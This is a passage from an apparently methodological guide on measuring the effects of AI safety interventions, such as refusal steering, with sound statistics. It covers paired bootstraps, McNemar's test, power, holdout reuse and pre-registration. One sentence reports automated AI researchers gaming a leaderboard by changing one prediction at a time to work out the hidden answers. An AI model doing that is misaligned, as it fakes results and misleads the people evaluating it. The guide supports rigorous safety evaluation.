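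Steering grids tested on small development sets should leave even more configurations tied for best. With 16 configurations, 50 prompts and the separate error of 4.5 points from the earlier examples, a configuration could be ruled out as the best only if another led it by about 16 points. With 500 prompts, a lead of about 5 points would be enough.

A large set of indistinguishable configurations still helps a researcher choose one. If the development prompts can't distinguish between nine configurations, the researcher loses little by taking the one with the lowest strength or the smallest loss of capability instead of the one with the highest score. The chosen configuration still needs a frozen test, because being in the set shows only that no other configuration was clearly better, and all nine might be useless.

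## How should the difference on the frozen set be measured?

The held-out gain comes from a limited number of prompts, so it needs an interval that shows how much of it could be chance.

Suppose the frozen set has 200 harmful prompts. The unmodified model answers 60 of them harmfully (30%) and the modified model 44 (22%), a gain of 8 percentage points. The full table of verdicts contains more information than the two totals:

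| | Modified model safe | Modified model harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model safe | 130 | 10 |
| Unmodified model harmful | 26 | 34 |

The intervention fixed 26 prompts and broke 10, which makes 36 discordant prompts.

### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap estimates how much the gain would vary between sets of prompts, using only the set the researcher has:

1. List the prompts, with both models' verdicts next to each one.
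2. Draw 200 prompts from the list at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep the two verdicts on each prompt together.
3. Calculate the difference between the two harmful-response rates in this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

In the example, the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. The earlier formula for the variance of a measured gain gives nearly the same result. With q = 0.18 and a gain of 0.08, the standard error is 2.9 points and the 95% interval is 2.2 to 13.8 points.

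Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because the formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for combined measures, such as the fall in harmful answers minus the rise in over-refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts are usually separate samples, so each bootstrap round should resample them separately. If each harmless prompt was written to match a harmful one, as in Dherin and colleagues' data, each pair should be resampled together.

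### Why the verdicts must stay paired

Researchers often mistakenly treat the two sets of verdicts as if they came from different prompts. The standard error is then 4.4 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 17, so the gain is no longer clear. With separate groups of prompts, the researcher would need about 440 in each group to match the precision of 200 paired prompts.

Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is also misleading. The intervals are 24% to 36% for the unmodified model and 16% to 28% for the modified one, so they overlap even though the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

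Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both versions of the model and others are easy for both. If the test set happens to contain many hard prompts, both harmful-response rates rise and the difference changes much less. In Miller's notation, with A and B as the two models' scores on a prompt:

$$\text{variance}_{\text{paired}} = \text{variance}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)}{n}$$

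In the example, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.55, and pairing removes just over half of the variance.

The benefit is greatest when an intervention changes few verdicts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examined methods for answering questions about long videos. Adding evidence to the prompt changed whether the answer was correct on only 2.5–7.5% of questions, while choosing different video frames changed more verdicts. A 3.0-point gain from the first method was therefore stronger evidence of a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from the second.

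Both models should also run at the same time and under the same conditions. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a system that steps in when a simulated robot arm gets stuck. They ran the unmodified robot policy on the same 324 episodes eleven times with identical code, and its success rate varied by 14.5 points, more than they could explain by chance. Comparing a new model against a baseline score saved from an earlier run could therefore produce a false gain of several points or hide a real one.

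### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the difference between the number of prompts an intervention fixes and the number it breaks is larger than chance would explain. If the intervention made no difference on average, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to be fixed or broken. With 36 discordant prompts, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10, in either direction, would be 1.1% (p = 0.011).

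There is also a quick approximation. With b prompts fixed and c broken,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

This is 7.1 in the example, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *RefusalBench* (2026) used this formula to compare how often different versions of Claude Opus refused the same biology prompts. The approximation is unreliable with few discordant prompts, so *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25.

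The prompts on which the verdicts agree don't affect the p-value, but they affect the size of the gain. If 26 fixed and 10 broken prompts came from a set of 2,000, the p-value would still be 0.011, but the gain would be only 0.8 points. Researchers therefore need to report an interval for the gain alongside the test. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals in models that read images, also reports the numbers of fixed and broken prompts for every comparison, so readers can recompute each test. If researchers test several measures and would count success on any one of them, Holm's correction applies to the p-values.

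### Several answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some verdicts would change between two runs of the unmodified model. Sheng and colleagues measured this effect in a robot with a "placebo", a second run without the correction they were testing. On the one task where the correction clearly helped, it turned 63.5% of failures into successes, but rerunning the robot without it turned 43.2% into successes.

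For the same reason, the intervention didn't cause all 26 fixes in the example. The net gain of 8 points is still a fair estimate, because on average a plain rerun breaks as many prompts as it fixes.

Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this noise. The researcher should first average the verdicts on each prompt and then compare the averages. With K answers from each model to each of n prompts, Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is

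$$\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}$$

Here ω² measures how much the true difference varies between prompts, and the σ² terms measure the randomness in each model's answers. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the σ² terms, while adding prompts reduces all the terms. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two kinds of variation "data noise" and "prediction noise", respectively.

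In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question (K) from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, increasing K further could not reduce it below 6.6 points.

Five answers to each of 200 prompts are not 1,000 independent results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points to a related confusion in Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts with a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives the share of prompts with a bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

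If the intervention involves training, the results also vary with the random seed of the training run. Resampling prompts doesn't capture this variation, because every resample uses the same trained model. In Sheng and colleagues' study, the gain on the task where the correction helped ranged from 13.4 to 17.4 points across three training seeds. With so few runs, reporting each result separately is better.

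### Prompts made from the same template

Safety test sets often contain several versions of one request, such as the same question asked about a different chemical or with a different jailbreak. An intervention that fixes one version will probably fix others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

The researcher can allow for this by resampling whole groups. In step 2 of the bootstrap, they draw templates instead of prompts, and include all of a template's prompts and verdicts each time it comes up. Several studies from 2026 do this with different kinds of group:

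- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.
- Sheng and colleagues ran each starting scene three times and kept the three runs together in all 20,000 resamples.
- *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) chose a prompt for spotting manipulated face photos and tested it on many image pairs from 40 people. It resampled the people. The chosen prompt's error rate on attacks was 12.5 points lower than that of another candidate, with an interval of 6.7 to 18.3.

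If each template has m prompts and the scores within a template have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. For a paired comparison, the scores are +1 for a fixed prompt, −1 for a broken prompt and 0 for an unchanged prompt.

Suppose the 200 prompts in the example came from 20 templates with ten prompts each. If the correlation between prompts from the same template were 0.1, the variance would nearly double and the interval would widen from 2–14 points to about 0–16. If it were 0.2, the interval would run from −2 to 18. On three public benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for grouping made standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large.

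*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured what happens when a test has few templates. Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 100 school mathematics problems from a benchmark with many versions of each problem. The last two columns show how often a 95% interval contained the true score.

| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary interval | Interval from resampling templates |
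|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals had about the same width in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. Resampling templates helped a lot but was still inadequate with only ten templates. On a set of 40 software tasks from two code repositories, resampling repositories gave intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because every resample was identical.

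When there are few groups, the researcher has to estimate the correlation from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought the coverage of Qiu's intervals back to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems. Qiu's scores are for single models, so a safety researcher measuring a gain would need earlier paired results to estimate the correlation. Writing more templates is better if there is still time. With the strong correlation in Qiu's data, increasing the number of problems per template from five to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

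All versions of one request should also go into the same set. If some are in the development set and others in the test set, the test prompts are not really new.

### How many prompts a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. For a paired test at the two-sided 5% level, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

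where q is the share of discordant prompts and Δ is the true gain. The researcher can estimate q from the development set. If q is 0.2, detecting a 5-point gain 80% of the time takes about 620 prompts. With 100 prompts, the test would detect it only about 20% of the time.

| Prompts | Chance of detecting a 5-point gain | Chance of detecting a 10-point gain | Gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
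| 50 | 12% | 37% | 16.5 points |
| 100 | 20% | 63% | 12.1 points |
| 200 | 36% | 90% | 8.7 points |
| 500 | 71% | over 99% | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 94% | over 99% | 3.9 points |

These figures assume unrelated prompts with one answer each, and the exact version of McNemar's test detects slightly less.

The last column is the minimum detectable effect, which, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* points out, is not the threshold for significance. With 100 prompts, a measured gain of about 9 points would be significant. A true gain of 5 points can reach that threshold only if chance inflates it, and the measured gains that did reach significance would average about 11 points. A small frozen set can therefore overstate a gain if researchers publish only significant results, even if they tuned nothing on it.

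### What a null result means

A lack of significant gain on a small frozen set doesn't prove that the intervention failed. In the earlier example with 50 frozen prompts, the gain was 18 points on the development set and 6 on the frozen set. If the intervention fixed six frozen prompts and broke three, the 95% confidence interval for the frozen-set gain runs from about −6 to 18 points, so the result is consistent with both no effect and nearly the whole development gain.

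To interpret an interval, the researcher needs to decide in advance what the smallest worthwhile gain is. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls a medical trial inconclusive if its interval includes both zero and the smallest effect that matters to patients. Applied to a safety intervention that needs a gain of at least 5 points, the same approach gives these readings:

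| 95% interval for the gain | What it means |
|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | The gain is large enough to matter |
| 2 to 14 | The gain is real, but may be too small to matter |
| −6 to 18 | Inconclusive |
| −3 to 3 | Any gain is too small to matter |

Sheng and colleagues set a rule of this kind before their test. They called two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference was entirely within 5 points of zero. If an interval included zero but extended beyond that range, they reported "no difference detected". They measured a gain of 6.9 points in 768 development episodes, but only 3.9 points in 3,888 test episodes, with an interval of 2.1 to 5.7. The development estimate probably had a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the drop.

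Power calculations are most useful before a test, and the interval is more informative afterwards. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from failed tools, estimated that its control experiments with 114 pairs could reliably detect only effects of about 17 to 19 points or more. It rightly warns against treating those null results as evidence of no effect. But one of the intervals ran from −5.3 to 5.3 points, which makes an effect as large as 17 points very unlikely. Calculating power from the observed effect adds no information, because the result depends only on the p-value.

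### Very small sets and rare harms

The bootstrap assumes that the sample represents all similar prompts, which may not be true if the set is very small. Suppose an intervention fixes four of 50 prompts and breaks none. The bootstrap interval runs from 2 to 16 points and excludes zero, but the exact McNemar p-value is 0.125. For the exact two-sided test to be significant at the 0.05 level, at least six verdicts must change, all in the same direction. If no verdict changed, every bootstrap resample would show a difference of zero, and the interval would have no width.

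Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) and its normal approximation contained one model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, despite 10,000 resamples, and both methods did badly in small paired comparisons. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, also warns that percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples.

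For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a broad prior and stays wide when there is little data. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that keeps the pairing. *The Uncontrolled Variable* uses Newcombe's method, a counterpart of the Wilson interval for paired differences.

Detecting a reduction in a rare harm takes far more prompts than most frozen sets contain. Kaur considered an intervention that halves a harmful-response rate of 1%. If the two models are tested on separate prompts, a two-sided test with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces this number, but the test would still need about 1,600 prompts even if the intervention never turned a harmless response into a harmful one.

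A test that finds no harmful answers still sets an upper limit on their rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so finding none in 50 prompts is compatible with a rate of almost 6%. With 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%.

### Errors that resampling leaves out

The bootstrap treats every verdict as correct, so its interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) compared two add-ons for reducing nudity in generated images, using 1,000 adversarial prompts and two underlying safety methods, SLD and SAFREE. When NudeNet, an automatic image classifier, was the judge, the new add-on's unsafe rate was lower than the other's by 12.8 percentage points with SLD (paired 95% interval 10.1 to 15.6) and 25.6 points with SAFREE (22.4 to 28.8). Other judges then rated the same images.

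| Judge | Advantage with SLD (points) | Advantage with SAFREE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 12.8 | 25.6 |
| Q16 | 13.1 | 26.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 30.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 28.1 | 41.8 |
| Human annotators | 28.8 | 34.8 |

All five agree that the new add-on is safer, but the human results are far outside both intervals. The first judge understated the advantage here, and could just as easily overstate it in another study. A researcher can check the discordant prompts by hand, and the earlier example has only 36 of them. This would catch changes that the judge reported falsely, but not real changes that it missed.

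Running more resamples makes the percentiles more stable but doesn't add data, so 100,000 resamples of 50 prompts still contain information about only 50 prompts. The number of resamples does limit how small a p-value can be. Chandrahas notes that a test with 10,000 resamples can't produce a p-value below about 0.0001.

A paired bootstrap on the development set also does not account for how the researcher chose the configuration. Each resample changes the prompts but keeps the same winning configuration, so the interval is centred on an inflated score. If 16 configurations have no effect and their errors are independent, the winner's 95% interval will be entirely above zero about 33% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. With 110 configurations, this happens about 94% of the time. To get a valid interval for the winner, the researcher needs fresh prompts or a method that accounts for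 the selection.

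## How can a tuned result be reported without selection bias?

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen configuration once on the frozen set and report that result. This estimate is right on average but can be noisy, as with Hu and Tang's check on 64 unused items.

This remedy uses up prompts. Suppose a researcher has 200 harmful prompts and 16 configurations, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. As in earlier examples, a fifth of the verdicts change and the configurations share half of the error variance. The table shows what the earlier formulas give for different ways of dividing the prompts.

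| Development prompts | Frozen prompts | Winner's real lead over the average configuration (points) | 95% margin on the held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 7.1 | no held-out gain |
| 150 | 50 | 6.9 | ±12.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.5 | ±8.8 |
| 50 | 150 | 5.6 | ±7.2 |

Moving half of the prompts to the frozen set makes the chosen configuration only 0.6 points worse on average. Measuring the gain is much harder than choosing a good setting, so keeping most of the prompts for development would be a mistake in this example.

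### Using a frozen set twice

A frozen set becomes a second development set once a researcher changes the configuration in response to the result on it. A researcher who tests five useless configurations on 100 frozen prompts and reports the best one will report a false gain of about 5 points on average.

Combining information from several looks at held-out data can bias a result more than picking the best score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 20,000 examples, half for training and half held out. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then built a classifier in which the 500 most strongly correlated attributes voted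 on the label.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half. The best of 10,000 unrelated random classifiers would score only about 52% on a set of that size. Each attribute was, by chance, slightly predictive on the held-out examples, and the vote combined these small advantages.

A safety researcher could make the same mistake by checking autoencoder features one at a time on the frozen set and then steering with every one that seemed to help. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation or a bootstrap would not solve the problem, because the same data would still be used both to choose the attributes and to score the result.

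### A holdout set that reveals less

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the researcher and the held-out data. The researcher can study the development set freely. For each candidate, the program does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the development set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (4 points in the experiment), give or take some random noise, it returns the development score. The researcher learns only that this score is roughly right.
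3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout prevented the false result in the random-label experiment. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried real information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. A one-sided version uses the budget only when the development score is too high, which suits a researcher worried about inflated gains.

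The method guarantees, with high probability, that every answer is close to the truth. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few candidates overfit. But the guarantee requires very large sets. By the theorem's formula, 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within 10 points of the truth would take about 1.4 million examples, even with a budget of one overfitted candidate. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments than their proof requires. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives later bounds, but with a 4-point threshold and 95% confidence, they can't guarantee an error below about 18 points, however large the set is.

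A second method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no. The reasoning behind it gives a practical rule for small sets. Suppose a researcher plans at most five attempts on the frozen set, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. Before any attempt, the only possible history is a run of failures, so the choice of the next candidate can't depend on the frozen prompts. Testing each candidate at the Bonferroni threshold for five tests, 0.01, therefore keeps the chance of a false success within 5%. The rule fails if the researcher sees the scores or reads the failed prompts between attempts. It also doesn't remove the upward bias in the measured gain of a candidate that passes.

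### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar safeguard for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and the displayed score is rounded to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 74% still shows as 70%, while one that scores 76% shows as 75%.

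Small lucky improvements therefore give the competitor no information. With a 5-point margin, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions the competitor makes. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for k submissions and n test examples. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of k. The Ladder achieves its better guarantee by tracking only the best score so far, so a submission that doesn't beat it gets no score of its own.

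For small sets, this guarantee is also too weak to be useful. Ignoring the constant factor, the formula gives an error of 11 points for 110 submissions on 10,000 examples, and 37 points for the same number of submissions on 200 examples. Actual errors can be much smaller. Blum and Hardt tested an ordinary leaderboard and a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, using submissions designed to create as much bias as possible. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real submissions from a Kaggle contest with little overfitting, this version of the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's.

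The Ladder would also have blocked one trick used by Wen and colleagues' automated researchers, who worked out the right answers by changing one prediction at a time. A single prediction moves the score by less than any sensible margin, so the displayed score would not have changed. But the protection weakens if one person uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several colleagues who query one frozen set separately and then share their results would create the same problem.

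### Splitting the same prompts many times

When prompts are scarce, a researcher can use the same prompts to choose and score a configuration, as long as no prompt is used for both in the same split. The researcher chooses the best configuration on a random half of the prompts, scores it on the other half, repeats this with new random halves and averages the held-out scores. Ye, Ran and colleagues used this method, with five random splits, to check steering vectors.

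Nested cross-validation is a more systematic version. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, five parts and sets one aside. They run the whole tuning procedure, including any cross-validation it uses, on the other four and score the winner on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been set aside once.

Tuning may select different configurations on different splits, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one configuration. This average is usually slightly pessimistic, because the configuration for each split is chosen using fewer prompts than the final one will be.

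If the researcher has saved every configuration's verdict on every prompt, repeated splitting needs no new model runs. However, any step that learns from these prompts, such as computing a steering vector, has to be repeated within each split. Decisions made after looking at all the prompts, such as dropping a layer that did badly, still bias the result. Different splits also share prompts, so the researcher can't treat ten splits as ten independent tests when calculating a confidence interval.

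### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues developed a protocol called SIREN, described in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, that combines repeated splitting with an interval that accounts for the choice:

1. Finish the tuning and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a separate pool of test items that the tuning never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
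4. Score every candidate on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with, say, ten random splits, and average the results.
6. Calculate how much each item influenced the final average, both through the scores in step 4 and through the weights in step 3. Multiply these influences by random numbers about 2,000 times to see how much the average would vary with a different pool of items.

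If candidate k scores $S_k$ on the first half, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top-scoring candidate. The weighted average is the expected score of one candidate picked at random with the weights as probabilities.

The interval calculation needs smooth weights. If the top scorer gets all the weight and two candidates are nearly tied, a few items can change the winner, and the calculation doesn't account for this jump. In simulations with two candidates and 500 items, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the top scorer got all the weight, and 93.7–96.0% of the time with smooth weights. Coverage was similar with pools of 100 to 2,000 items. For ten candidates, the average interval was 12.9 points wide with 100 items and 5.5 with 500.

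Another simulation compared two equally good systems on 500 items, one with 3 candidates and the other with up to 50. When the systems were compared by their best scores, the one with 50 candidates appeared better 94% of the time. Its score was 4.0 points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low under SIREN. SIREN's intervals for the two systems always overlapped, so neither was wrongly judged better, although requiring intervals not to overlap is a much stricter test than comparing two scores.

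### What SIREN estimates on real tasks

Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used random search and the prompt-tuning tool DSPy, each with four budgets. The shortlists had six or ten candidates, and the evaluation pools had more than 1,000 questions. The reference in this table is the average that SIREN's weighting would give over 100,000 random splits.

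| Subject and search | Best score minus reference (points) | SIREN minus reference (points) | Best score agrees on whether tuning helped | SIREN agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 | 0.0 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | −0.1 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +0.1 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | −0.2 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

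These results make SIREN look much more accurate, but the reference value uses SIREN's own rule. The experiments set τ to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. If one of ten candidates leads the other nine by 10 points, its weight is only 10.9%. SIREN was therefore estimating roughly the average score of the whole shortlist, and the best candidate's true score may be higher.

On mathematics, Phi-3.5 scored 19.2% with the default prompt. After random search with the smallest budget, SIREN's estimate was 17.4%, which suggests that tuning hurt. But when Zhang and colleagues picked the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, it averaged 23.5%, which is the figure a developer needs if they will deploy the best prompt.

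Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about whether tuning helped in 165 of 176 cases. Luck apparently added little to the best score with such large pools and short shortlists. The results do not show that SIREN is more accurate for someone who deploys the winner.

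Lowering τ brings SIREN closer to that goal. In the example with ten candidates, the leader's weight rises to 23% at τ = 0.1 and to almost 100% at τ = 0.01. But very uneven weights bring back the problem with near ties. The proof also applies only to a fixed shortlist and a pool that the search never used. If the researcher looks at the result and resumes tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover the next result.

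### Correcting the winner's score afterwards

Sometimes no unused items remain. Xu and colleagues, in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much of a leaderboard winner's score came from luck, using only the scores already on the board:

1. From the N tasks, draw a smaller number m at random with replacement. They use m = N^0.9, which is 268 tasks out of 500.
2. Find the top model on these m tasks, and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the m tasks.
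3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, and subtract the result from the winner's published score.

The resamples need to be smaller than the original set because some of the measured gaps between models are due to luck. An ordinary bootstrap treats those gaps as real, so nearly equal models change rank less often than they would on new tasks. In smaller resamples, the noise is larger relative to the gaps, so these models change rank more often.

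Xu and colleagues tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and checking the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation with known true scores, the winner's average overstatement fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The method corrects for the average winner's luck, so a particular winner's corrected score can still be too high or too low.

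On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this correction. Across the 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

A safety researcher could apply the same method to a steering grid by resampling prompts, keeping each prompt's verdicts for all configurations and the unmodified model together. The calculation would have to include every configuration the researcher tried, even those dropped early. Xu and colleagues warn that the correction can leave some bias or remove too much when the true differences are about as large as the noise, which is common in steering grids. The correction also doesn't account for selective reporting or for candidates designed in response to earlier scores. A corrected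 development gain is therefore better than a raw one, but it doesn't replace a gain measured on held-out data.

### Using every candidate instead of picking one

A researcher can also avoid the selection step by averaging the results of all the candidates. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested this with seven models that judge whether an image, or an image with a question, is unsafe. They wrote 15 versions of the instruction and recorded the probability of "unsafe" each model gave under each version. They compared the version that did best on 8,109 development examples with a plain average of all 15 probabilities.

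The average had lower log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 13. Its calibration error, the gap between the stated probabilities and how often content was unsafe, was clearly lower in 12 combinations and clearly higher in two.

The winner's curse can't explain most of the average's advantage, because with 8,109 examples, luck makes little difference among 15 prompts. The average even beat the best single prompt chosen with the test labels in 13 of the 14 combinations. Single prompts tended to be overconfident, and averaging moderated their extreme probabilities. For two models, selecting by log loss chose prompts that, more often than not, gave safe examples higher unsafe scores than unsafe ones, apparently because those prompts were less confident when they were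 wrong.

Weng and colleagues got a different result when they also used the development labels to correct the probabilities. They chose one prompt together with its correction, and fitted a correction to the average across prompts in the same way. On new examples from the development benchmark, the single prompt had lower log loss for all seven models. On the other benchmark, the average had lower log loss for six of the seven. In this study, selection worked well when the new data resembled the development data, but averaging was safer when they differed.

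Averaging all 15 prompts takes 15 model runs per input. Averaging a typical set of three gave 60% of the full set's improvement over a typical single prompt. But averaging didn't solve distribution shift. With thresholds set to flag 5% of safe examples in the development data, the uncorrected average flagged 17.4% of safe examples on the second benchmark.

A researcher can average a classifier's probabilities but not 15 different steered answers. For steering, the nearest equivalent is to report the average gain over every configuration in a grid fixed beforehand. This average doesn't depend on which configuration scored best, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate it. It shows whether the method works at typical settings, but a developer who deploys one setting still needs a held-out score for that setting.

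### Which remedy to use

The prompt counts in this table are rough guides based on the calculations and experiments above.

| Data available | Search | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred unused prompts | Any size, finished before the test | Score the chosen configuration once |
| A few hundred unused prompts | A few backup candidates | Reveal only pass or fail, stop at the first pass, and divide 0.05 by the planned number of attempts |
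| Tens of thousands of held-out examples | Many rounds that respond to earlier scores | Thresholdout if every candidate needs a score, or the Ladder if only the best does |
| One pool of 100 to 1,000 prompts | A fixed list of configurations, all scored on every prompt | Repeated splits or nested cross-validation |
| A tuning set and a separate pool of at least 100 prompts | A frozen shortlist with near ties | SIREN, with τ chosen to match how the developer will pick |
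| No unused prompts, but saved verdicts for every candidate | A fixed list of configurations | Correct the winner's score and label it as an estimate |
| Few or no development labels, or deployment data that may differ | Several reasonable candidates written in advance | Average a classifier's probabilities, or report the average gain over the whole steering grid |

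## What does pre-registration add to a frozen test set?

A researcher who has frozen the prompts and the configuration can still decide how to score the answers after seeing them. In the earlier example with 200 frozen prompts, the intervention fixed 26 prompts and broke 10, a gain of 8 points (p = 0.011). Suppose eight of the 26 "fixed" answers are gibberish. The gain stays at 8 points if the researcher counts them as safe, but falls to 4 points (p = 0.18) if they count as harmful. Leaving those prompts out gives nearly the same result as counting the answers as harmful.

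The researcher can still choose among judges, measures and tests. They can also decide how large a gain counts as success, how much over-refusal to accept, and whether to publish a disappointing result.

Pre-registration means settling these choices in a time-stamped plan before seeing the results. Medical researchers have long registered their trials. Psychologists took up the practice more recently, as large replication projects cast doubt on many published findings. In the best-known project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

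Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI researchers should preregister their experiments. To show how much a result can depend on choices that preregistration would fix in advance, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other options gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed a stronger effect than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have reported a few versions from either end of this range and presented them as a robustness check.

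Vaccaro notes that pre-registered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who register their plans may also study different questions.

### A plan for one steering test

Suppose a researcher has tried 110 steering configurations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless development prompts and chosen one configuration. Before running it on the frozen set, the researcher could register a plan like the invented example below. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

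| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Refusal vector added to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 14, strength 1.5 |
| Versions | Hashes of the model files, steering code, analysis code and frozen prompts |
| History | 110 configurations tried, development gain of 14 points, no model yet run on the frozen prompts |
| Primary measure | Harmful-response rate without steering minus the rate with steering, one answer per prompt |
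| Judge | One named model version, with its exact instructions attached |
| Exclusions | None; an empty or incoherent answer counts as harmful on a harmful prompt and as a refusal on a harmless one |
| Sample size | 620 unrelated harmful prompts and 620 unrelated harmless ones, with no later additions |
| Interval | 95% paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples |
| Over-refusal limit | Upper end of the 95% interval for the increase below 3 points |
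| Success | Interval for the gain entirely above zero, and over-refusal within the limit |
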